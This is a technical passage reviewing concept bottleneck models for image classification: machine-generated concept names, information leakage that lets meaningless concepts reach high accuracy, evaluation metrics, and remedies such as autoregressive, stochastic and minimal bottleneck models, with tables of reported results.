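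*Discover-then-Name* (2024) trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and gives each feature the name whose text vector is closest to the feature's direction. The features then serve as the bottleneck for any image dataset, and each new dataset requires training only a linear layer. The paper reports that the features were consistent and had fitting names, and suggests that much larger autoencoders could help with fine distinctions, such as between bird species.

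*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* instead extracts features from a network already trained on the task. GPT-4.1 names each feature after seeing ten images that strongly activate it, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images for each concept, in grids of 25, and a new concept encoder is trained on these labels.

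As described earlier, a name may fit only the images used to choose it. The labelling step addresses this problem because the concept encoder learns from judgements about the name, not from the original feature's activations. The name can still be poor. On skin lesions, GPT-4.1 produced some names about skin tone, apparently because the highlighting had drawn attention to the skin around a mole.

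*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep only the features a task needs. It starts with a sparse autoencoder's pool of features and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier trained on the same underlying network, then adds concepts one at a time.

1. It predicts the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the concepts chosen so far, and calculates the remaining error.
2. Among the inputs with the largest errors, it finds parts that influenced the teacher but not the current bottleneck.
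3. From the features active in those parts, it adds the one that best accounts for the remaining error.

The final label predictor is trained with nested dropout. At each training step, the method picks a random cut-off in the order in which the concepts were selected and sets all later concepts to zero, so the predictor learns to work with any number of concepts. At test time, it can stop adding concepts once its confidence is high enough, using few for easy inputs and more for hard ones.

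Naming comes last, when only a few dozen concepts remain, so each name can be tested on generated or edited images and a person can check the results. Stammer and colleagues report accuracy close to the teacher's on six image and two text datasets, with about a tenth as many concepts as other annotation-free methods use. However, for tasks with many classes, selection can begin with one class-specific feature per class, and such a feature may represent little more than the class itself.

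### Why a large vocabulary may be no bottleneck

*Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes CLIP-based bottlenecks as projecting an image vector onto a bank of concept vectors. If v is an image vector with d numbers and T is a matrix with one row per concept, the concept scores are

s = T v

An ordinary linear classifier would skip the concepts and calculate w · v for each class. Suppose now that T has rank d, meaning that d of its rows are linearly independent. Then some matrix T⁺ satisfies T⁺T = I, where I is the identity matrix, so v = T⁺s and the scores contain the entire image vector. A label predictor that gives the scores the weights (T⁺)ᵀw calculates

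((T⁺)ᵀw) · s = w · (T⁺T v) = w · v

This is exactly the ordinary classifier's output. The derivation never uses the meaning of the concepts.

For example, if d = 2 and two nonsense words have the text vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), an image (v₁, v₂) gets the scores s₁ = v₁ and s₂ = v₁ + v₂. The label predictor can reproduce the classifier 2v₁ − 3v₂ by calculating 5s₁ − 3s₂. For the image (0.5, 0.2), both give 0.4. With d = 512, any 512 words with linearly independent vectors are enough, and random words normally meet this condition.

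The label-free pipeline has the same weakness because its concept encoder and label predictor are both linear. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the network's features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*.

With fewer concepts than features, the bottleneck does impose some limit. Srivastava and colleagues prove a bound for k concepts with random weights. If E is the average squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weights w, then

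E ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and E = 0 when k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. With 256 random concepts and 512 features, the bound is half what it would be with almost no concepts.

These results apply to label predictors that can use every concept freely. A penalty that leaves only a few weights per class can prevent a predictor from learning the necessary combination of concepts, so the number of concepts used for each class matters as well as the total.

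### Random words as concepts

Experiments confirm that meaningless concepts can work well. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones gave the same accuracy as GPT-3's, but with 64 their accuracy fell sharply. Phrases that combined random colours with the word "wings" beat the fully random ones when the list was short, so meaning helps when the bottleneck is small.

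The random concepts for handwritten digits discussed earlier showed a similar effect on a small scale. Tapli and colleagues tested for this effect on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Linear bottlenecks exceeded 85% accuracy with random strings of letters and with terms from an article on Roman law, and changing the concept list had almost no effect on accuracy.

Tapli and colleagues then made the concept encoder non-linear by placing a ReLU between two linear layers. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when the concepts were random strings. They conclude that the change forces predictions to pass through the concepts.

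That conclusion is too strong. A fall of 25 points from 85.5% still leaves about 60% accuracy on 100 classes with meaningless concepts. The non-linear encoder also learns to reproduce scores that are themselves linear in a vision-language model's image vector. If it reproduced them perfectly, the rank argument would apply to that vector instead.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them to shares that add up to 1, and calculate the entropy, which is low when a few concepts stand out. The highest possible entropy is ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

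| Concept list | ImageNet100 | Birds | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.31 | 3.08 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.49 | 4.51 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.57 |

The relevant concepts have the lowest entropy on every dataset, but the differences are small on the bird dataset, even though its concepts are the human-made attributes. The measure can reveal an unsuitable list of concepts but cannot show that the scores are correct, since a vision-language model can respond strongly to the wrong concept.

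### Limits on the number of effective concepts

Srivastava and colleagues responded to these problems with a limit on how many concepts the label predictor uses. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of classes)

If the predictor uses three concepts for crows and seven for ravens, NEC is 5. They recommend comparing models at NEC = 5, because a person can easily inspect five concepts.

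Models trained without the limit often rely on more than their five most important concepts, so showing only those five does not fully explain their decisions. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's decisions changed, as did 81% of the *Language in a Bottle* model's. Only 0.12% changed for their own model, which was trained at NEC = 5.

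The table gives accuracy at NEC = 5. The last column uses a network trained on the bird species, and all the others use CLIP's image features.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Birds | Birds, bird-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.6% | 29.5% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free | 84.1% | 56.5% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 sentences scored by CLIP | 78.7% | 44.8% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
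| Detector-grounded | 88.6% | 65.7% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, the NEC limit separates random concepts from meaningful ones. In the last column, however, random concepts score 15 points higher than the label-free ones. The network used there had already learned to tell the species apart, so even random mixtures of its features probably contain a lot of information about the species. NEC limits how many concepts the predictor uses for a class but not how much information each concept carries.

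NEC also suits some models better than others. The method from *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* uses every concept for every class, so at NEC = 5 it can use only five concepts in total. With those five, it identified 3.6% of the birds.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* points out a related problem for tasks with few classes. With three classes, NEC = 5 allows at most 15 concepts, even if different images of one class need different explanations. The paper therefore counts concepts for each decision. A concept's contribution is the size of its value times its weight, and the count is how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach a chosen share of the total, usually 95%. If the contributions are 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the first two make up 90% of the total and the first three make up 98%, so the count is 3. The number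 of contributing concepts (NCC) is the average of this count over all images and classes.

The same paper found a serious flaw in the detector-grounded method. The detector searches for a class's concepts only in images of that class. If GPT-3 proposes a concept for ravens, every positive label for it comes from an image of a raven, so the concept encoder can learn to recognise ravens, whatever the concept's name. The method came close to the ordinary network's accuracy on birds even with random words as concepts and an NCC of only 1.5.

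When the detector searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell for both real and random concepts, and the real ones gave only slightly higher accuracy at low NCC. The next table compares the methods at NCC = 5 using this corrected version.

| Method | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| Autoencoder on CLIP, better of two versions | 48.1% | 43.9% | 60.2% |
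| Detector-grounded, corrected | 69.1% | 64.6% | – |
| Autoencoder on the task's own network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

Features from the task's own network did best, within 3 to 7 points of the ordinary network. On birds, they clearly beat random words at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the advantage largely disappeared at 10 or more. Even under strict NCC limits, random words remained far more accurate than chance. The paper acknowledges that limiting NCC does not eliminate leakage.

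### Whether the labels are correct

High accuracy under a strict limit does not show that a concept is present when the model reports it. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* by comparing reported concepts with human annotations on three datasets. They gave every method the datasets' own concept lists, so that poor concepts proposed by a language model could not affect the results. The table gives precision, then recall, for three models used as annotators. LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images.

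| Annotator | 3D shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

The annotators did worst on the 3D shapes, where the concepts were simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on few such computer-generated images. They measured much higher precision for Grounding DINO on birds than the 72% found by Srivastava and colleagues, so the result depends on how the detector is set up. The version of LLaVA they tested was small, and larger models may do better.

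In the 2026 study described earlier, Debole and colleagues also compared their method, which uses 340 labelled images, with models trained on machine-made labels. Each cell below gives the F1 score for the answers, then the AUC for the concepts, where 0.5 is chance. (The 2025 paper reports much lower AUCs for several of the same models, some of them well below chance, so it may have calculated them differently.)

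| Dataset | Label-free | Detector-grounded | 340 labelled images, CLIP features | All images labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D shapes | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Faces | 0.99 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.62 | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| Skin lesions | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.43 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.91 |
| Birds | 0.67 / 0.45 | 0.60 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 0.92 | 0.69 / 0.97 |

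On faces, the label-free model predicted the answer better than the model with full human labels, but its concept predictions were much worse. On birds, its concept predictions were slightly worse than chance, yet its answers were almost as good as the fully labelled model's. Its explanations would often list features that the bird did not have.

The 3D shapes show that a short concept list does not prevent leakage. There were only 42 concepts, but the task was just to detect a red pill shape in the image. A linear classifier needs only one useful direction in the image features to do this, and 42 inaccurate concepts can easily contain it.

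The 340 images were 0.7% to 7% of each training set. On faces and skin lesions, a linear classifier trained on the same labels did about as well as the new method when both used DINO features. A few hundred correct labels and a good pretrained network may therefore be enough in such cases.

In the 2025 study, Debole and colleagues also measured leakage. They ordered the concepts from least to most related to the answer, then tested whether the model's values for the first few concepts predicted the answer better than the true values did. Their score averages any such advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 3D shapes, it was 0.64 for the label-free model and 0.18 for a model trained on human labels. On faces, it was 0.92 for the detector-grounded model and 0.41 for the human-labelled one. On birds, human labels gave the higher score, 0.10 compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for machine-made labels.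 Machine-made labels therefore do not always increase leakage by this measure, although inaccurate concepts can also score low because they carry less information than the true ones.

Most studies of discovered or newly proposed concepts have no human annotations to compare with. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* tested concept predictions against further labels from GPT-4.1 and found an average AUC of 0.90 on birds and 0.81 on skin lesions. This shows that the concept encoder could learn how GPT-4.1 applied each name, but the predictions and the test labels would share any mistakes GPT-4.1 made consistently. For comparison, the corrected detector-grounded model scored 0.62 and 0.73 against its own detector's labels. Some of its skin-lesion concepts, such as "warm to the touch", cannot be seen in a photograph.

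Poor concept scores also make interventions difficult. In *Chat-CBM*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that bottlenecks based on CLIP activate too many concepts at once, and too unreliably, for a user to find the ones worth correcting. Their method instead gives the names of the ten highest-scoring concepts to a language model, which chooses the class and accepts corrections in ordinary language.

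### The case for machine-made concepts

The main argument for these methods is that they save time and money. Describing the bird photographs took people roughly 700 hours. *Language in a Bottle* estimates that GPT-3's sentences cost about 20 cents per class, or some 200 dollars for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Naming and labelling the 2,648 ImageNet concepts taken from a sparse autoencoder cost about 420 dollars with GPT-4.1. Oikarinen and colleagues needed at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor for any of their datasets. The savings depend on the method, however, since running Grounding DINO on every ImageNet image for every concept would take around 300 processor-days.

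Machine-made concepts also cover the many tasks, in fact most, that have no concept annotations. Oikarinen and colleagues describe theirs as the first concept bottleneck model to scale to ImageNet. Features from a sparse autoencoder may include patterns that no expert would have thought to list. Machine-made concepts can also help explain errors. In one skin-lesion image, a model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and misdiagnosed the lesion. Setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis.

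The loss of accuracy can be small. With the strongest combination of networks that Tapli and colleagues tried on ImageNet100, the bottleneck scored 96.1% and a linear classifier on the same features scored 96.6%. The bottleneck learned partly by imitating the linear classifier, and Tapli and colleagues say such models still need testing for leakage. On birds pasted onto new backgrounds, Srivastava and colleagues' model matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 69.8%, although class-specific labels may have helped it.

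Cost and coverage are the best supported of these advantages. Accuracy close to an ordinary network's is weaker evidence for a bottleneck, because a bottleneck built from random words can achieve it too. Developers who want to rely on the explanations need some human labels to check them, and the results with 340 images suggest that they can also use these labels to repair many of the concepts.

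## Remedies that limit what a concept can carry

Researchers have tried to stop leakage by rounding concept values, rejecting unfamiliar inputs, cutting connections between concepts and answers, and penalising extra information during training. All of these can reduce accuracy when the concept set is incomplete.

### Rounding and independent training

The simplest remedies are rounding and independent training. In the hidden-bit example, one concept's output also reveals an unannotated fact u. Rounding turns outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 both into 1, while under independent training the label predictor never learns to treat them differently.

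Rounding also discards real uncertainty. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) keep some of it in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* by drawing each concept at random according to its probability and averaging the label predictor's answers over 200 draws. In the raven example, "large" has a probability of 0.10. The label predictor gives "raven" a probability of 0.88 if the bird is large and 0.12 if it is not, so the expected average is 0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.20.

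This average still depends on the exact concept probability, so joint training can bring the leak back. Suppose the label predictor in the hidden-bit example learns to give "yes" a probability of 2/3 when it receives 1 and zero when it receives 0. The encoder's probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 then give averages of 0.60, 0.40, 0.27 and 0.07. With a threshold of 0.5, the model gets all four cases right, although c alone allows at most 75% accuracy. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by training the encoder and the label predictor independently.

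### Modelling how concepts depend on each other

Hard models are often less accurate than soft ones, even when their concept set is complete. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to encoders that predict each concept separately. Suppose a blurred photograph shows, with equal probability, either a mammal with fur or a reptile with scales. Sampling fur and scales separately gives the animal both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time, so half the samples describe an impossible animal.

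Their autoregressive model predicts the concepts in order, and each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x, c₁) × … × p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

If it draws "fur" first, it can then give "scales" a probability of zero.

Interventions are harder in this design because a user may correct a concept that comes late in the order. If the user enters "scales", for example, the model weights each draw by the probability it would have given to "scales" after the earlier concepts in that draw. Draws with fur get a weight of zero, so correcting "scales" also corrects "fur".

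Havasi and colleagues tested the model on the bird dataset and on hospital records, where 22 concepts such as "severe fever" determine a warning score from 0 to 15. Both concept sets are complete. Concept accuracy here is the share of examples for which the model gets every concept right, a much stricter measure than the usual average across concepts.

| Model | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: score | Birds: all concepts right | Birds: species |
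|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model nearly matched the best soft model on the bird dataset and slightly beat it on the hospital records. Correcting concepts made the soft joint models worse and the hard models better. After corrections, the autoregressive model did best on both datasets.

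Some of the improvement on birds probably comes from longer training. The soft independent model and the plain hard model train their concept encoders in the same way, yet their concept accuracy differs by 20 points. Havasi and colleagues trained the soft models for 60 passes through the data, the hard model for 150 and the autoregressive model for 200. The hard bird models also had a more flexible label predictor. The hospital records are therefore the fairer test. All of these models had 20 passes there, and the soft independent and hard models tied at 38.7%. The autoregressive model gained about two points in both columns.

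*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024) represents dependencies between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution over their logits. For each image, the encoder predicts a mean for every logit and a covariance for every pair. The model draws logits from this distribution, converts them to probabilities, and uses these to sample a zero or one for each concept as input to the label predictor.

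When a user corrects some concepts, a standard formula for normal distributions updates the others. For one corrected concept i and another concept j, it is

new mean of j = old mean of j + (covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (new logit of i − old mean of i)

For example, suppose "mainly yellow" has a mean logit of −1, "yellow crown" has a mean logit of −0.5, both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.8. A user reports that the bird is mainly yellow. If this raises the first logit by 2.58, the second rises by 0.8 × 2.58 = 2.06. The probability of a yellow crown, computed at the mean logit, rises from 0.38 to 0.83.

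If corrected logits were set to the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used, confirming a concept would lower its logit when the model was already more confident than the 95th percentile, and this would push related concepts the wrong way. Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the value that best fits the correction within a 99% confidence region around the prediction. With one concept and a variance of 1, the logit can move by at most 2.58. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* keeps the percentiles but extends the covariance to unnamed variables, so a correction can change those too.

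Before any corrections, the stochastic model identified 69.9% of the birds, compared with 67.7% for a plain hard model and 69.2% for an autoregressive one. Its main advantage was a faster rise in accuracy over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or overtook it only when users had corrected nearly every concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to the autoregressive model's independent training. The stochastic model uses joint training and averages over draws, so it could in principle leak in the way described above.

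The stochastic model's concept probabilities were also better calibrated, with an average error of 1.9% on birds compared with 2.4% for the hard model. This helps users decide which concepts to check first. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which adapts the method to trained models, cites a selection policy that halved the prediction error after an average of 12 corrections, whereas choosing concepts at random took 43.

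These models need more computation. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 15 times as long as theirs to make predictions on birds. They measured no difference in training time, but *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* found that the stochastic model took 9 times as long to train on birds as an ordinary bottleneck, and the autoregressive model took 14 times as long. That comparison used a frozen image network, which probably made the extra time for the concept layers more visible. The number of covariances also grows with the square of the number of concepts, from about 6,000 for 112 concepts to almost 400,000 for 892.

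### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) treat leakage as a problem of inputs that differ from the training data. Their model is designed first to align its concepts with the factors that generated the image. Alignment requires each learned number to depend on only one factor, such as size, and to consistently rise or fall as that factor increases.

The model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few random variables and reconstructs it from them. Some of these variables are concepts trained with labels, and the label predictor receives only these. The rest help with reconstruction. Each class also has a prototype, the centre of the region where its training examples lie.

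At test time, the model rejects an input that it reconstructs poorly or that lies too far from every prototype. Marconato and colleagues set both thresholds to accept 95% of the training examples.

The GlanceNets paper tested for leakage with a version of the digit parity experiment. It trained the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5" only on images of those two digits, then used the two outputs to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The leakage score is twice the distance between accuracy and 50%, so 64% accuracy gives a score of 28%. An ordinary bottleneck scored about 28%, while GlanceNets scored about 2% with the rejection step and about 30% without it.

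The score is low largely because the model rejected about 85% of the images, and the researchers gave each rejected image a random label, which guarantees chance accuracy on those images. If the remaining 15% had leaked as much as in the version without rejection, the score would still have been only about 4.5%. The same thing happened in a test with simple shapes that moved to new positions, where leakage was 98% without rejection and negligible with it.

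Alignment alone did not prevent leakage in these results, although *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) states that GlanceNets avoid leakage because they optimise for alignment. GlanceNets did achieve better alignment than ordinary bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 2023 paper also notes that the model needs a moderate number of concept labels, and that matching the factors behind an image differs from matching a person's own vocabulary.

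Rejecting an input makes sense when it is unlike anything in the training data, since the model's concepts may mean nothing there. But rejection cannot stop leakage on familiar inputs. In the hidden-bit example, all four cases occur in training, so the model would accept every one. In their original digit experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues also trained and tested on the same eight digits.

### Restricting which concepts affect which answers

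An ordinary label predictor can use every concept for every class, so information about one class can leak through an unrelated concept. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* introduces CREAM, a model in which a person specifies the permitted connections in advance and the weights of all other connections are fixed at zero. On a dataset of clothing pictures, for example, the scores for "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt" depend on the concept "tops" but not on "shoes".

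CREAM can also restrict how concepts influence each other and use a softmax to make some of them mutually exclusive.

The clothing data have ten classes, and one version has only eight concepts. A classifier given the true concept values was 60% accurate. An ordinary soft bottleneck reached 91.2%, so it must have leaked information. CREAM reached 57.1% without its optional side channel. The researchers switched the restrictions on and off to find out which one mattered.

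| Restriction | Accuracy with independent concepts | Accuracy with mutually exclusive concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Links between concepts only | 90.3% | 67.6% |
| Links from concepts to classes only | 57.3% | 57.3% |
| Both | 57.4% | 57.1% |

Restricting the links from concepts to classes was enough to remove the surplus accuracy. When those links were unrestricted, mutual exclusivity removed only part of the surplus.

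These restrictions can't guarantee that a model is free of leakage, because they control which values reach each class but not what a value contains. The hidden-bit example has one concept and one answer, so there is no connection to remove. A soft value for "tops" could carry a code for the type of top. CREAM apparently did not learn such a code here, but the test measured only accuracy above the ceiling, so it would miss leakage in a model that stays below it. The method also requires someone to know the right connections.

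Decision trees offer another way to control leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) compares the decision paths of a hard model with those of its soft counterpart. In the hidden-bit example, the hard tree can split only on whether c holds, which leaves a branch where half the answers are "yes". The soft tree would split that branch again at 0.75. The extra split shows where the model uses leaked information and which inputs are affected, so a developer can decide whether to allow it.

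### Minimal concept bottleneck models

The remedies so far leave the usual concept loss unchanged. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that this loss is the source of leakage. The loss requires each concept's representation to be sufficient (to contain all the information about the concept) but does not require it to be minimal (to contain nothing else). A representation that encoded the whole image would still satisfy the loss.

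The paper's minimal concept bottleneck model adds a penalty for the surplus. If Z_j is the representation of concept j, X the input and C_j the true concept value, the surplus is

I(Z_j; X | C_j)

the information that the representation contains about the input once the concept is known. In the hidden-bit example this is 1 bit, because the output reveals u. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives only half a bit, because it counts only information about the answer.

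Calculating this quantity directly would require the distribution of Z_j among all inputs with the same concept value, which is unknown. The method replaces it with an approximation q(z_j | c_j), which predicts the representation from the true concept alone. This gives an upper bound:

I(Z_j; X | C_j) ≤ average of KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The right-hand side exceeds the left by the average KL divergence between the true distribution of Z_j given the concept and the approximation q. This difference can't be negative, so reducing the right-hand side lowers an upper bound on the surplus.

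The formula becomes simple when both distributions are normal with fixed variances. The encoder outputs a mean f_j(x) and adds random noise with a variance of 1. The approximation q has the same variance, and its mean g(c_j) is 3 if the concept holds and −3 if it does not. The divergence is then

½ (f_j(x) − g(c_j))²

so the penalty is a squared error that pulls every image with a black wing towards 3 and every image without one towards −3. The full training loss is

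L_Y + β × (concept losses) + γ × (squared errors)

where β and γ are chosen weights.

For example, suppose the encoder outputs 4 when c and u both hold and 2 when only c holds. Each output is 1 away from the target of 3, so the bound is 0.5 nats, or 0.72 bits. The actual information about u is roughly 0.49 bits, because the noise makes the two cases overlap. If both outputs move to 3, the information and the bound fall to zero. The noise is essential because without it, a label predictor could still separate 3.01 from 2.99.

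The penalty also discourages justified uncertainty. If an image leaves a 70% chance that a concept holds, the squared error is smallest when the representation is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3 = 1.2. This differs from the representation of a clear image with the same concept value, so the penalty stays above zero even though nothing has leaked in the usual sense.

To intervene, a user sets the representation to 3 or −3, which avoids the percentiles that ordinary models need. The method can also directly represent a concept with several values, such as colour. Ordinary models split such a concept into separate yes-or-no concepts, and in one small test a model of this kind often gave several values a probability near 1 at once.

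### Results on incomplete concept sets

The experiments deliberately left some relevant facts out of the concept lists. In MPI3D, which shows objects held by a robot arm, the task is to name the object's shape. The concepts and the arm's horizontal position together determine the shape, but no concept covers the position. In the coloured-room images, the missing facts are the colours of the floor and wall. On CIFAR-10, the models used 64 of 143 concepts proposed by GPT-3, and on the bird dataset they used 12 of 27 groups of attributes. On AwA2, which contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, they used 20 of 85 attributes as concepts.

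Each cell gives the uncertainty reduction ratio (URR), which here measures surplus information about the missing facts, followed by task accuracy.

| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Hard, autoregressive | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% / 99.9% | 28.2% / 24.2% | 10.7% / 92.7% | 0.0% / 24.9% |
| Coloured room | 18.1% / 100% | 18.4% / 29.7% | 2.5% / 100% | 0.0% / 30.1% |
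| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% / 73.8% | 18.2% / 68.9% | 18.0% / 72.4% | 17.6% / 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% / 77.6% | 3.9% / 75.5% | 3.4% / 78.3% | 2.4% / 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% / 91.1% | 1.6% / 89.9% | 1.0% / 90.6% | 0.7% / 88.7% |

The strong penalty removed all the measurable information about the missing facts on the two sets of controlled images, but almost none on CIFAR-10. On birds, the fall from 3.8% to 2.4% is uncertain because the ranges across training runs overlap. The paper acknowledges that complete removal is difficult on highly varied images and suggests that success depends on the capacity of the image network.

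A model can have a low URR and still leak. With the weak penalty, the coloured-room model had a URR of only 2.5% but named every shape correctly, putting its accuracy about 70 points above the hard model's. Its representation must have contained a lot of information about the shape that the concepts did not. URR does not detect this because it measures information about the floor and wall colours, and a model can encode the shape without encoding much about either colour. Accuracy fell to the hard model's level only with a stronger penalty.

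Conversely, the URR can make the hard model look leaky even though its binary answers are not. On MPI3D its URR was 28.2%, the same as the ordinary bottleneck's, yet its accuracy was only 24.2%. The researchers measured the URR on the real-valued representation, before the model turns it into zeros and ones. In the hidden-bit example, the difference between 0.9 and 0.6 would count as leakage at that stage, although both values later become 1 and the label predictor never receives the difference.

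The paper treats this as a weakness of hard models because their internal representations remain difficult to interpret. This weakness matters if someone inspects the real-valued outputs or reuses them in another model. But the label predictor receives only the rounded concepts, and if users also see only those, the URR overstates the problem.

Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the ordinary bottleneck's error. On CIFAR-10 and birds, minimal models with a weak or medium penalty gained the most from corrections, especially when users corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where every model had a low URR, the methods performed almost identically.

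### Penalising all information about the input

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* uses a different penalty. Writing Ĉ for the predicted concepts, it limits I(X; Ĉ), all the information they contain about the input, while rewarding information about the answer. The penalised quantity has two parts:

I(X; Ĉ) = I(C; Ĉ) + I(X; Ĉ | C)

The first part is information about the true concepts, which the model should keep, and the second is the surplus. In the hidden-bit example, each part is 1 bit. The minimal model penalizes only the second part, one concept at a time. Here the penalty applies to both parts, and the concept and task losses determine what is worth keeping.

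So the objective can favour leakage that helps with the answer. In the hidden-bit example, encoding u when c = 1 adds half a bit of information about the answer and half a bit about the input. With a penalty weight β of 0.5, the value used in the main experiments, the gain is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.25, so the objective favours keeping the leak. The same is true for any β below 1, provided the outputs are close enough together that the concept loss hardly changes. Encoding u when c = 0 increases the penalty without helping with the answer, so the penalty should remove that part. The method is therefore better suited to removing irrelevant information than task leakage.

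The first of two versions estimates I(X; Ĉ) by comparing the probability of an image's concept values given that image with their probability across randomly chosen images. The second replaces this estimate with an entropy-based bound. The bound initially reduced accuracy on birds to 60.8%, and it worked well only after the researchers stopped the entropy term from changing the image encoder.

The table gives results for the first version on birds. The oracle impurity score (OIS) covers leakage between concepts.

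| Model | Species accuracy without penalty | With penalty | OIS without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.6% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| Hard, independent | 64.4% | 69.1% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 76.1% | 77.4% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Embedding model trained for interventions | 75.9% | 77.3% | 8.7% | 6.1% |

Accuracy rose in all four models, and impurity fell clearly in three. Interventions on the bird data also became more effective. The soft joint model's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrected concept groups, was 54.4% without the penalty and 64.6% with it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced 64 of the 112 concepts with random ones. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and some models became slightly less accurate. The paper's leakage table for AwA2 also repeats the bird figures for two models without the penalty, so the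 bird results are safer to rely on.

The penalty probably did not cause these improvements in the way the theory describes. In the soft joint model, information about the input increased, which the researchers interpret as keeping more of what matters for the task. Changing β from 0.1 to 0.9 had almost no effect on accuracy. In the hard independent model, accuracy rose by almost five points while impurity hardly changed.

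Unlike the originals, the new models also add random noise to their concept values. Noise alone can make training more robust and hide small differences between values. Testing a model with noise but no penalty would separate the effect of the noise from that of the penalty, but the lowest reported β is 0.1.

### Whether the loss of accuracy is a fair objection

Strict remedies can make a model useless. On MPI3D, the minimal model lost 75 percentage points of accuracy when the penalty removed the leak. Better training cannot avoid such a loss, because a label predictor that receives only the true concepts cannot distinguish between inputs that share them. Hospitals and companies rarely have complete concept lists, and few would accept a large fall in accuracy for a cleaner explanation.

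*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the fall should not count against the method, because the 75 lost points came from information that none of the concepts describe. The same is true on a smaller scale in the clothing data, where at least 31 of the ordinary model's 91 points could not have come from the true concepts.

The reply is convincing about explanations, but it does not make the less accurate model more useful. Someone who needs correct answers may reasonably prefer the leaky model, as long as nobody presents its concepts as the full reason for its predictions.

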